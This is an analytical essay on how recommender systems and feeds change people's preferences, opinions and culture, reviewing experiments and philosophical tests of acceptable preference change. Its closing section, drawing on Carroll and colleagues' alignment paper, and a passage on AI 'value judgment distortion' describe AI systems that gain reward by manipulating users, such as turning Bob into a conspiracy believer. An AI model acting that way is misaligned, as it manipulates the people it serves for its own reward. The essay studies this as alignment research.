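In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Green and Chen tested whether risk scores change how people weigh risk. They asked 2,140 members of the public to make simulated decisions about pretrial release or government loans, with or without a risk score. In the pretrial cases, people who saw scores became more sensitive to increases in the risk they perceived, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan cases, they became more averse to risk in general, which reduced the aid they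 granted by 8.3%. The scores made people's predictions more accurate, but the change in how they weighed risk offset some of the benefit.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring a value, because it separates the risk people perceive from the importance they give it. But it measured how people weighed risk while looking at a score. Participants might return to their earlier standard when deciding without one, which would mean the score had directed their attention without changing what they care about.

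An experiment in a real court in Dane County, Wisconsin, found a weaker effect. Researchers randomised whether a judge received a risk score in each case, and Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) report in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Experienced judges may have firmer views about acceptable risk than members of the public do. The design could also miss a lasting change in values, because the same judge decided cases with and without scores. If months of seeing scores had made the judge more cautious, both sets of decisions would have become stricter, and comparing them would not have revealed the change.

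### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in how they measured change, how long people were exposed and whether anyone checked on them afterwards.

| Experiment | Measure separate from the feed | Exposure | Check after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| False ratings and song prices | Yes, price offers | One session | No |
| Sleep reminders | No | Usually one clip | Eight weeks |
| Spotify podcasts | No | Up to two weeks | Eleven weeks |
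| X, algorithm switched on | Yes, surveys | Seven weeks | No |
| Facebook and Instagram, algorithm switched off | Yes, surveys | Use before the trial | The trial was itself a removal |
| Hostile posts on X | Yes, surveys | One week | The next day |
| Five alternative rankings | Yes, surveys | Up to six months | No |
| Risk scores in simulated decisions | Yes, decisions | One session | No |

The two experiments with long follow-ups measured only behaviour, while those that asked about opinions had little or no follow-up. Together they don't show whether a new opinion or taste lasts without the system that produced it.

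The political results conflict less than they seem to. X's algorithm mainly changed the slant and sources of what people saw, and it affected their views on current issues but not their feelings about the parties. Piccardi and Stray changed how much hostility or goodwill people saw, and this affected those feelings. In each case, the change in content affected the attitude most closely related to it. Views on a recent event are probably also easier to change than loyalty to a party, which people may have held for decades.

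Some of the disagreement also comes from how small the effects are. If Facebook had split 23,377 people into two equal groups and made no statistical adjustments, it would have missed a true effect of 0.027 standard deviations, the size Stray and colleagues found, nearly half the time. Adjusting for people's earlier answers makes a miss less likely, but a result of "no measurable effect" can still be compatible with a very small one. The Facebook results are strong evidence against large effects from the changes tested.

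### What short trials cannot show

A short trial can miss a slow change. If a feed moved opinions by 0.01 standard deviations a month, the total after three months would be 0.03, and researchers would need about 17,000 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting it. After five years at the same rate, the change would reach 0.6 standard deviations, which is a large effect for a feed.

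A comparison of two experiments suggests that the effect of a calmer feed levels off early. In Piccardi's experiment, people became about 2 degrees warmer towards their opponents in a week, a rate that would add up to more than 50 degrees over six months. Stray and colleagues found a change of about 1.5 degrees in the gap between the parties after several months. The two studies used different rankings and slightly different measures, however.

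Average shifts can also be small when a minority of people change a lot. An average shift of 0.03 standard deviations could come from everyone moving slightly, or from 3% of people moving by a full standard deviation and the rest not at all. The second possibility would matter more if the concern is radicalisation. Gauthier and colleagues had too few participants to test reliably for differences between groups, and finding a small group of strongly affected people would take even more participants.

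Most trials change the feeds of a few people and leave everyone else's the same. A participant whose feed becomes calmer still talks to friends with ordinary feeds and reads posts by people whose incentives haven't changed. Changing the ranking for everyone could also change what people choose to post. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings would have a larger effect if a platform adopted them for all its users, which is plausible but untested. Using the same software for both groups can also make the measured effect too small. In the sleep-reminder experiment, the app could apply some of what it learned from the treated users' clicks to the control group.

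Finally, almost everyone in these experiments had already used recommenders, so the control groups show what happens under the usual system, not what people's tastes would have been without recommenders.

A platform could avoid much of this by assigning new users at random to different recommenders. Every few months, it would ask them about their opinions or have them rate random songs without labels. After two years, it could move half of each group to the other recommender, delete the profiles it had built of them, and keep asking the same questions. If the people who changed recommenders kept their earlier tastes, the first recommender probably had a lasting influence. Outside researchers can do parts of this with browser extensions and paid volunteers, but they can't reset a profile or choose which feed a new user sees first.

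## Effects on culture and shared values

A recommender can change a society in ways that an experiment on individual users would miss, even a two-year trial on new users. Such a trial would measure only what the recommender does to the people who use it. A culture also depends on what musicians and writers decide to make, how much people copy each other, and whether the same formula selects what they all see.

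When many outlets use the same formula, their mistakes don't cancel out. Suppose each of ten radio stations has a 30% chance of overlooking a good new band. The chance that all ten overlook it is about six in a million if they choose independently, but 30% if they all use the same ranking.

### Songs made for the score

Record companies can adapt to a ranking by releasing different songs. *Playing to the Algorithm* (Schnidman, 2026) estimates how far Spotify's recommendations have led them to do this. It combines Spotify's daily lists of the 200 most-streamed songs in the United States with 100,000 sessions drawn from a Spotify dataset covering July to September 2018. The session data include whether people skipped or finished each song and whether an algorithm had chosen it.

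In his model, a company with a finished song estimates the chance that a listener will play it:

P(play) = P(recommended) × P(play if recommended) + P(not recommended) × P(play if not recommended)

The company converts this into a share of Spotify's revenue over three years and releases the song if the revenue would cover its costs. For songs that reached the top 200, Schnidman puts the median cost at $1.9 million.

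Schnidman concludes that Spotify's system favours shorter songs than listeners do. An extra 68 seconds lowers the odds that someone finishes a song by about 17%, but lowers the odds that they play at least 30 seconds of it by only 2–3%. However, he uses what people finish as a stand-in for what Spotify recommends. Short songs are easier to finish whoever picked them, so the gap is weak evidence about Spotify's system.

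The study's best-known figure, a 40-second shortening, comes from a separate analysis of songs on Billboard's Hot 100 chart. Songs became about 12 seconds shorter after Spotify reached the United States in 2011, and another 24 seconds shorter after it introduced recommender systems in 2015. Schnidman gives the total as 40 seconds, though the two figures add up to 36. He says this is a correlation and doesn't establish the cause. The 24 seconds would include the effect of anything else that shortened pop songs after 2015.

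The model suggests a much smaller effect. When Schnidman replaced Spotify's recommendations with random ones, 248 of 749 songs no longer covered their estimated costs. His claim that songs would be 8 seconds longer compares the remaining songs, which averaged 210 seconds, with the ones that dropped out, which averaged 202. But the remaining songs were already on the market, so removing the others raises the average by less than 3 seconds, from about 207 to 210. However, companies in the model can only release a song or withhold it, so the model doesn't account for bands that cut their introductions to get more recommendations.

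Schnidman also estimates that personalised recommendations leave listeners 1.9% better off than random ones and 5.3% better off than popularity-based ones. With popularity-based recommendations, only 297 of the 749 songs would be profitable, though some would become very profitable. He measures listeners' welfare by adding up the value of the songs on the market, so his estimate includes the benefit of a larger catalogue but not the benefit of making good songs easier to find. He also infers that value from what people play and assumes that their tastes stay fixed. The estimate therefore covers how well the market serves existing tastes, but not whether a culture with other songs would have produced tastes that people would be happier to have.

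### Posts made for the feed

People who post on social media also notice which posts do well. One Polish party told Facebook that it had made its posts more negative after the 2018 ranking change. X now labels posts written to attract replies.

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that most research on feeds overlooks how ranking affects what people post. People learn to post the kinds of messages that the ranking rewards, which gradually changes what is available for everyone to read. Experiments that find no change in readers' beliefs therefore don't rule out a serious effect on the supply of information.

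Suppose 10% of posts are hostile when a platform starts ranking by engagement. Authors see that hostile posts spread further and write more of them, and after five years the share is 20%. Researchers then give half their participants a chronological feed, in which 20% of posts are hostile, while the others keep a ranked feed, in which 28% are. The experiment measures the effect of going from 28% to 20%. It can't detect the effect of the earlier rise from 10% to 20%, because that rise affects both groups.

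Clementson's article is a commentary and doesn't show that the supply has changed. Kevin Munger, a political scientist, goes further and suggests that audience feedback on producers is "by far the largest effect" of social media, but he derives this from a theoretical model. In 2021, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues reported some direct evidence that people learn from feedback. They found that Twitter users who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage were more likely to express it later. But those likes came from other people, and the study didn't isolate how much the ranking contributed to them.

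The argument also applies to *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026), which followed two large groups of Americans, one during the 2020 election and one during the pandemic, and tracked their online activity. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in their ability to tell true claims from false ones. This is good evidence against a large direct effect on users. But if false claims that succeed on social media also spread through television and family conversations, people who rarely use social media will hear them too, and comparing heavy and light users will understate the damage.

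That response could explain away any null result, so Clementson's claim needs evidence from the posts themselves. Because X has published its weights, researchers could test whether authors write fewer posts meant to draw replies after X stops rewarding such posts, and whether the same authors' newsletters, which X doesn't rank, stay the same.

### Variety within and between people

Critics accuse recommenders both of trapping people in separate niches and of making everyone the same. These effects can't both happen to the same people at once, but either can happen whether each person's listening becomes broader or narrower. The table shows three ways Juan, Wei and Saanvi might divide their listening. Overlap is the share of listening time that any two of them give to the same genres.

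| Listening pattern | Genres per person | Overlap | Largest genre's share of all listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juan plays only folk, Wei only jazz, Saanvi only metal | 1 | 0% | 33% |
| Each plays half their old genre and half pop | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Each plays folk, jazz and metal equally | 3 | 100% | 33% |

A music service can broaden what each person hears while making listeners more alike, for example by introducing three people who each listen to a different genre to the same pop hits. It can also make listeners less alike by steering three people with the same broad tastes toward a different genre each, so that each person hears fewer genres. Something similar to this second case happened in Spotify's podcast trial.

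Earlier research had suggested a "diversity paradox": recommenders broaden each person's choices but concentrate choices overall on fewer items. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* tests this by simulating two years of shopping on Amazon and listening on Last.fm, a site that tracks what people play. The simulation used eight recommenders and varied how often people followed their suggestions, from never to always.

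At the end of the two years, people who followed recommendations more often generally spread their choices more evenly, especially on Last.fm. But on Amazon, total purchases became more concentrated. The study measures concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every item gets equal use and approaches 1 if a few items get nearly all of it. With one recommender, the coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did.

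Over time, however, each person's choices became less evenly spread, no matter how often they followed recommendations. The researchers conclude that the apparent broadening is illusory. But the same decline occurred when nobody followed any recommendations, so the recommender can't be the whole cause. The simulated users often returned to things they had bought before, which would narrow their choices by itself. The individual measure also ignores how many different things a person chooses. Someone who buys two items once each has the same Gini coefficient, 0, as someone who buys fifty items once each.

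Whether people became more alike depended on the software. Three of the recommenders more than doubled the similarity between Amazon shoppers, while none raised the similarity between Last.fm listeners by more than about 15%. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier set of Amazon simulations, in which the effect on similarity ranged from a 110% increase to a 33% decrease. The most accurate recommender produced the decrease.

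Data from real listeners are also mixed. *Changing Their Tune* (Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg, 2018) followed people who switched from buying music to streaming it. Six months later, they were playing 49% more music and hearing 32% more artists (Kiger, 2018, *How Spotify Broadens Your Musical Tastes*), and playing superstars slightly less.

The same researchers, Knox, Datta and Bronnenberg, then compared pairs of listeners. Their 2017 paper, *The Impact of Music Streaming on the Similarity of Listening Behavior*, reported that adopting Spotify made people's listening less alike for at least five months. A later version, *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020), found that adopting Spotify made people's listening more alike overall, but less alike after adjusting for the greater amount of music each person heard.

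The adjustment matters because hearing more artists creates overlap by chance. If two people each pick 10 artists at random from 100, they will have one in common on average. If each picks 13, they will have 1.7 in common, though nothing has steered them towards the same music. The adjusted result is therefore better evidence on whether Spotify steers everybody towards the same artists. The unadjusted result is more relevant to shared culture, since two people who know the same song can talk about it however they found it.

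The project's later results are less favourable to Spotify. Knox and Datta (2023), in *Platform-Guided Consumption Similarity*, examined whether the service makes listeners more alike by focusing their listening on promoted artists. *Does Music Streaming Favor the Mainstream?*, MSI's short summary of research on this question, reports that the service does favour those artists and makes listeners more alike, while overall diversity stays about the same.

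None of these comparisons isolates the recommender's effect. A subscriber can try another artist at no extra cost, while someone who buys albums has to pay for each one, so people might have explored more even if Spotify had recommended nothing.

### Copying and chance in a music market

People also copy each other, which can make the cultures of different groups diverge arbitrarily. To study this, Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where 14,341 people could listen to and download unfamiliar songs (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, 2006). *Of Songs and Men*, a later mathematical analysis, describes the design. The site offered 48 songs by little-known bands. Some participants saw no information about other people's choices. The researchers assigned others to separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier members of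 their own world had downloaded each song. They tested two strengths of social influence, with eight worlds for each.

All the worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, so differences between their charts had to come from chance and from listeners copying one another. Stronger social influence made the most popular songs more dominant and success harder to predict. Quality only partly determined success, though the best songs rarely did badly.

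Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the data and found that download counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. The counts therefore seem to have directed people's attention without changing their taste, which was enough to give the worlds different hits.

The experiment is also relevant to ranking software, because a song's position on the page affected whether people tried it. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) notes that the original design didn't separate this effect from the effect of the counts. It cites a later experiment in which position contributed more to unpredictability than social influence did. Another experiment it cites, run in a supervised computer lab, found no social influence. The study's own experiment,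 with volunteers recruited online, again produced different trends in different groups.

*On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) argues that markets can be predictable even when listeners copy each other. If a site puts the best songs first, copying helps those songs succeed. But a real service has to find out which songs are best, mainly from what people have already played. If it ranks new songs by early plays, it may turn a lucky start into lasting success. Researchers could compare hits across the experiment's eight worlds, but a country where most people use one service is like a single world, so nobody can make that comparison to see which hits were accidents.

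### When the number becomes the goal

A score can also change what people count as success. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture in a 2024 article of that name. A person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and that version comes to dominate their decisions. Nguyen's examples include step counts on fitness trackers and likes on Twitter.

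Suppose a folk singer wants to write songs that people in her town will sing at weddings and funerals. She joins a streaming service, which shows her how many plays each song gets, and after a year she is writing shorter songs. She may need the money, or a producer may have convinced her that short songs are better. The change is value capture only if she now treats plays as the point of writing songs. Changing what she earns or what the service shows her could help distinguish these explanations.

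| Why she writes short songs | Plays stop earning money, but she still sees the count | Plays still earn money, but she can't see the count |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive: plays pay her rent | She returns to longer songs | She keeps writing what earns most |
| Persuasion: she believes short songs are better | She keeps writing short songs | She keeps writing short songs |
| Value capture: plays are her goal | She keeps trying to get plays | She looks for another number or slowly returns to her old standard |

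Value capture affects shared values if whole communities adopt the same metric. A folk choir and a metal club may have different ideas of a good performance. If both start judging performances by play counts, they will share a standard that neither developed, even if their music still sounds nothing alike. Nguyen compares this to buying values "off the rack". Institutions design their metrics to be easy to compare and add up across many people, so they can't be tailored to one person or choir.

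Like counts are a plausible case of value capture, because most users earn no money from them. But likes also bring attention and status, which many people wanted before they joined. Brady's finding that people repeat what gets likes could therefore reflect either value capture or a response to incentives. A better test would ask new users what makes a post worthwhile, then have them judge their own posts a year later, with the like counts hidden for a random half. If people had adopted likes as their standard, the judgments of those who could see the counts should match the counts closely, even where the counts conflicted with their original answers.

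Play counts are weaker evidence that values have changed when money is at stake. The companies in Schnidman's model want only profit, and they still favour songs that suit the algorithm. A more convincing example would be amateurs who earn almost nothing from streaming but still drop songs they love because few people play them.

It can also be hard to tell whether an organisation has undergone value capture. Facebook turned the rich idea of meaningful contact between people into a points score that executives were reluctant to see fall, which looks like value capture. But the company relied less on the score once it no longer increased visits, suggesting that the score had mostly been a means to growth.

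The concept is open to several objections. It is hard to tell whether a number is replacing someone's judgment or improving it. If nobody plays the song a singer considers her most moving, she may have misjudged it. Simple public numbers can also protect people from narrow local standards, as when a singer ignored by her town's critics can point to 50,000 listeners elsewhere. And some people like having a clear target. Nguyen accepts part of this, since his book *Games: Agency as Art* (2020) defends the pleasure of adopting simple goals during a game. But players can put those goals aside when the game ends, while a musician's play count remains. How often people are captured in this way, rather than just annoyed or encouraged by a number, remains an empirical question.

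### Other reasons culture may have changed

Some of the changes that people blame on recommenders began earlier. Schnidman's chart data show hit songs getting shorter from 1990 onwards, and he found that the arrival of digital sales, years before Spotify reached the United States, was associated with a fall of about 21 seconds. He also found that listeners' preferences moved slightly towards longer songs between 2017 and 2021, which is evidence against changing taste as the reason songs got shorter in those years, but not in earlier ones. Americans had also been growing colder towards the opposing political party for decades. Hesmondhalgh (2021) warns that many criticisms of streaming's effects on music culture repeat old anxieties.

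Cheaper production could explain much of the growth in variety. Someone with a laptop can now record an album at home and distribute it worldwide, so listeners would have more niche music to choose from even without recommendations. MIDiA Research's *Has music reached peak fragmentation?* (2025) says that hits dominate listening less than they used to, and attributes this to both recommendation algorithms and the internet's openness to new artists. Cheap recording matters less for hits, because most of their cost is marketing. Schnidman cites a report that one Rihanna single cost about $78,000 to produce and $1 million to market.

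The strongest rival explanation for shorter songs is how streaming services pay. Spotify counts a play once it passes 30 seconds and divides revenue according to each song's share of those plays. An hour of listening produces 15 paid plays if the songs last four minutes and 20 if they last three. Record companies would therefore gain from shorter songs even if Spotify recommended music at random.

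*The Platformization of Music* (Eyre, 2026) describes how streaming has almost completely replaced buying records and listening to the radio. That shift changed prices, payments and recommendations within a few years of each other, so comparing music from before and after can't show which of those changes affected it. Spotify has since begun to require longer plays before it pays for certain kinds of tracks. If those tracks get longer while similar ones under the old rule don't, and Spotify recommends both in the same way, the payment rule is probably responsible.

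## Which changes of preference are acceptable

If a recommender changes what somebody wants and then supplies it, the person's satisfaction doesn't show that the change was good, because almost any successful change would produce the same satisfaction. The philosopher Jon Elster raised this problem for social policy in *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter from a book first published in 1983. He asked why we should judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants when people's options may already have shaped those wants. His example is the fox in the fable, who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox thinks he loses nothing by going without them, but he thinks so only because he can't have them.

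The preface to Elster's *Sour Grapes* considers the extreme case, in which people's preferences adapt completely to whatever happens. Every policy would then satisfy them, so their satisfaction would give no reason to choose one policy over another. Likewise, a feed that fully adapted its users' preferences to whatever it showed would always get perfect ratings.

### Four cases and six tests

Four invented cases show how hard it is to find a better standard:

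- A music service mixes jazz into the playlists of a rock fan who finds jazz tuneless. A year later she loves it and goes to concerts.
- A games app moves a man from free puzzles to slot machines and then to betting real money. He bets most nights, loses $400 a month and wishes he didn't want to.
- A news feed shows a woman with moderate views more and more extreme articles. She now thinks political violence is justified, and she is grateful to the feed for opening her eyes.
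- A poorly paid warehouse worker wants to become a nurse. A jobs site rarely shows her nursing courses, because few people on her income enrol in them. After some years she says nursing never really appealed to her, and she is happy with the site.

The table applies six tests to these cases. Several of the verdicts are debatable.

| Test | Jazz | Gambling | Extreme politics | Giving up nursing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
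| Would the person have approved beforehand? | Perhaps | No | No | No |
| Does the person approve afterwards? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the person approve at both times? | Perhaps | No | No | No |
| Could the preference survive knowing its cause? | Yes | Yes | Depends on the articles | No |
| Was the influence free of manipulation? | Yes | No | Depends on the articles | Yes |
| Is the person better off, whatever they now prefer? | Probably | No | Probably not | No |

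### Approval before and after

Asking for approval beforehand protects people from changes they would dread. Whether the rock fan would approve of coming to like jazz depends on what the service asks her. She would say no if it asked whether she wanted to hear jazz, but she might say yes if it asked whether she would like to enjoy more kinds of music. Her second answer would express a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or how they may be changed.

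A sincere answer may still be badly informed. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people things they couldn't learn any other way and also change what they value. Someone deciding whether to have a child therefore can't fully know what it will be like, or be sure of keeping the values they are using to decide. Learning to love jazz is a much smaller change, but the rock fan, too, is judging something she can't yet appreciate.

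Requiring users to approve changes to their preferences beforehand also protects harmful preferences they already have. An extremist might object to a feed that would lead them out of their movement as strongly as a moderate reader would object to one that would lead them in.

A well-known defence of accepting a change of preference if the person approves of it afterwards comes from the theory of nudges. Nudges are changes in how options are presented that steer people without forbidding anything. In 2008, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein has since acknowledged that it is reasonable to ask whether this means their judgment before or after the nudge.

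Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses Paul and Sunstein's concern that this test often seems to give the wrong answer when a nudge leads to an experience that changes a person's values. In a blog post of the same name, he imagines a government that nudges him into adopting a child. He would approve afterwards, because by then he would value bringing up that child. But Thaler and Sunstein meant nudges to help people achieve their existing ends, and this one would have given him a new end. The reader's gratitude to her news feed is equally weak evidence in the feed's favour. A musician who had undergone value capture might also approve, since she would now be judging her life by play counts.

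A stricter version of the test asks whether people endorse their new desires. Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to be moved by the craving. This distinction explains why the gambler's nightly bets don't amount to approval, although an engagement metric would record them as approval. The stricter test doesn't help with the reader, who completely endorses her new politics.

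Desires about desires can also come from a bad source. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she had no such disobedient desires. Friedman thinks it is far from clear that the wish to be obedient should take priority, since that wish may be what her upbringing distorted. Similarly, a feed that changed a reader's opinions could also have changed the reader's standards for judging opinions.

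Requiring a person's approval both before and after a change rules out the changes in the gambler, the reader and the worker, and allows the jazz listener's if she had wanted to broaden her taste. But it lets the earlier self veto any change. Under this rule, someone brought up to believe that women shouldn't study could never acceptably change their mind.

Pettigrew proposes that people facing such choices weigh their different selves against each other. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he suggests thinking of a person as a group of past, present and future selves. The present self decides on behalf of the group, so it owes some consideration to the future selves who will live with the result. It may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices. According to a University of Bristol page on his project, he takes a person's overall utility to be a weighted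 average of their utilities at different times.

Suppose the present self gets a weight of 0.6 and the future self 0.4. The rock fan rates a life with only rock at 6 and a life as a jazz lover at 5. If she came to love jazz, she would rate that life at 9. The jazz life then scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.6, more than the 6 for the rock life, so the change is worth making even though she doesn't currently want it.

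The reader rates staying moderate at 7 and becoming an extremist at −10. If her extremist self would rate that life at 10, it scores 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 10 = −2, and she should stay moderate. But if extremism made her so fervent that she rated it at 40, it would score 10, which is higher than the 7 for staying moderate. The method therefore favors changes that make people fanatical. Capping the ratings would prevent this, but choosing the cap would be another value judgment, because the ratings of two selves, like those of two people, have no common scale.

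Pettigrew allows different people to use different weights, which is reasonable when they are choosing for themselves. It is less reassuring when a platform chooses for them, because the platform doesn't have to live with the result and may earn more from some of a person's selves than from others.

### How the preference came about

The reader's approval would be more convincing if we knew how she had reached it. Elster distinguished the fox's adaptive preference from character planning, in which people recognise their limits and deliberately learn to want what they can have. If the worker had looked at the fees and hours of a nursing course and decided to make the best of her present job, she might have ended up with the same preference. The decision would then have been her own, though her situation might still be unjust.

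Colburn thinks Elster was right to distinguish adaptive preference formation from deliberate character planning but never explained the difference clearly. Consciousness alone can't be the difference, since people get hungry without deciding to, and nobody thinks that hunger threatens their autonomy. Colburn takes autonomy to mean deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision, and he thinks covert influence undermines it. He calls an influence covert if it would no longer explain the preference once the person knew about it.

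One of his examples is a cinema that flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. People who then want ice cream think they want it because it is delicious. They can't sincerely give the hidden frames as their reason. If they learn about the frames, they either find other reasons to want ice cream or come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving.

The cause of the worker's preference is hidden from her. She says nursing never appealed to her, but she stopped wanting it because it seemed out of reach. If she realised this, she could no longer explain her choice by saying that nursing was dull. The jazz listener, by contrast, can say, "I heard so much jazz that I came to like it", and go on liking it.

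The reader is harder to classify. Suppose the feed showed her 400 political articles in a year and 390 were from one side. If she holds her views because she thinks she has weighed both sides, learning this should weaken them. If she has read the opposing arguments elsewhere and can answer them, it may make no difference. A platform could show users this history and see whether their views change. However, a view that survives isn't necessarily independent of the feed, because people are good at finding new reasons for what they already believe.

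Colburn argues that freedom from covert influence is necessary for independence, but leaves open whether it is sufficient. The gambling case suggests that it isn't, because the man may understand exactly how slot machines keep people playing and still be unable to stop.

A test for manipulation handles the gambling case better. *Online Manipulation* (Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, 2018) describes manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. It differs from persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and from coercion, which openly takes away acceptable alternatives. Suppose the app learns that the man is most likely to bet after midnight when he has just lost, and sends him a free spin then. He may understand how slot machines work but not know that the app chose the moment when he was least able to resist.

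The jazz service passes this test if it only plays songs. It would be closer to failing if it displayed false ratings to raise the listener's opinion of the songs. The news feed fails if it learned to show the reader frightening articles when she was anxious, but not if it mainly gave her arguments she could examine.

The jobs site did not manipulate the worker, because it never exploited a weakness in her. It left out nursing courses because it predicted, perhaps correctly, that she wouldn't click on them. A change of preference can therefore be unacceptable even when no manipulation caused it.

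It is also unclear whether manipulation has to be deliberate, since software trained on clicks could learn to offer the midnight free spin without anyone planning it. If it did have to be deliberate, a company could avoid the charge by not examining what its software had learned.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI systems, uses the related category "value judgment distortion" for cases where the AI changes a user's sense of right and wrong in a way that doesn't reflect the user's authentic values. For instance, the user may adopt the AI's confident moral verdict without thinking critically about it. Researchers can search a transcript for the verdict and for signs that the user questioned it, but they can't identify the user's authentic values this way. Those values may themselves have come from earlier conversations.

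### Benefit apart from preference

The worker's case suggests judging a change partly by how it affects people's lives, whatever they now prefer. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* distinguishes Elster's objection that adaptive preferences aren't autonomous from a criticism by Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. In their capability approach, Sen and Nussbaum consider what people are actually able to do and be, such as staying healthy or getting an education. People who adapt to hardship can report more well-being than their circumstances warrant, as LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains.

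On this view, the jobs site has harmed the worker by making a career harder for her to find, even though she is content with the site. The gambler has lost money and sleep. The jazz listener has gained a source of pleasure and lost nothing important.

The political case is harder because "extreme" only describes how far a view is from the usual ones. In the United States of the 1830s, a newspaper that persuaded readers to demand the immediate abolition of slavery was also leading them to an extreme position. To apply an independent standard, someone would have to decide which political changes are improvements, and few people would trust a platform to do that. The reader's support for violence is easier to judge because it threatens other people. A platform can refuse to promote violence without claiming to know what is good for her.

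Somebody also has to decide what counts as a benefit. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, asks whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions have the standing to decide. It also asks when an AI system may, for a user's long-term good, resist what the user says they want. Most people would accept some resistance to the gambler's bets, particularly since he wishes he didn't want to bet. But they would object if a music service replaced rock with jazz because it considered jazz better for people.

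A narrower standard is whether people can still choose and change their minds. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that satisfying an induced preference isn't the same as flourishing. Its criteria are whether people have meaningful options, understand the relevant consequences, can refuse or leave, can revise their aims, and have a say in how the system is run. The jazz listener can go back to rock whenever she likes, but the gambler struggles to leave, the worker can't see one of her options, and the reader may no longer follow anyone who disagrees with her.

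This standard gives plausible verdicts in all four cases without ranking jazz against rock or one party's policies against another's. It still requires value judgments, since somebody must decide which options are meaningful and which consequences are relevant. It would also permit some bad changes, because a person with every opportunity to reconsider can still end up with cruel opinions.

*Post-AGI Economies* (2026) argues that weighting autonomy like any other preference works only if preferences are stable, informed and free of manipulation, because autonomy is also a condition under which people form their preferences. If an app gradually taught people not to mind losing control, a formula that counted autonomy only as a preference would give it less weight as they lost it.

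### A decision process with changing rewards

Some of these tests have mathematical counterparts. Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which has four parts: the possible states of the world, the available actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. The software searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

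*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person's "cognitive state", written θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Actions can change θ as well as the world. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, which can score any action, even one taken while the person is in a different cognitive state. A person can therefore object now to what a system would do after changing them.

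If one policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, the system should follow it. Otherwise, someone has to choose which of those reward functions count. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. In each round, the system either shows him conspiracy content or does nothing.

| Who is scoring | Do nothing | Show the content |
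|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Showing the content makes Bob a believer from the next round on, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. The next table compares two policies under the paper's eight notions of alignment. Each policy runs for three rounds, starting with Bob as he is now.

| Notion | Whose scores count | Always do nothing | Always show the content |
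|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's in each round | 30 | 100 |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | 30 | 300 |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Natural shifts | Those Bob would have had without the system | 30 | −300 |
| Constrained real-time | Bob's in each round, if his θ changes only as it would have without the system | 30 | Ruled out |
| Myopic reward | Bob's now, for the next round only | 10 | −100 |
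| Privileged reward | One chosen Bob's, here the original | 30 | −300 |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Bob's, each with a veto | Allowed | Vetoed |

A system that maximizes real-time reward turns Bob into a believer. It loses 100 points in the first round, but the scores he gives as a believer in the next two rounds more than make up for the loss. Carroll and colleagues say that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use this standard, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time.

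Final reward corresponds to approval afterwards, and it gives even more reason to change Bob. One round would be enough, because the believer scores that round at 100, while the original Bob would have given doing nothing a 10. The paper compares this to training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers.

The other six notions leave Bob's beliefs alone in this example but have problems elsewhere. Initial reward is a form of approval beforehand. If Bob was already a believer when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep showing him conspiracy content. Even if something else changed his mind, the system would try to restore his old beliefs. Myopic reward would also keep a believer believing, and it can favour clickbait that gets a click now but leaves the user disillusioned.

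Ignoring later preferences doesn't always remove the incentive to change someone. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate being one. Left alone, he never pursues the ambition, but the system could push him to. A system that optimizes initial reward makes him a poet and keeps him one, although he then rates each round −10. Using the natural-shifts notion leads to the same result, because he would have kept his ambition without the system. The earlier penalty for preference shifts in recommenders used a similar standard.

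Privileged reward works if somebody chooses the right Bob, but choosing him is the original problem.

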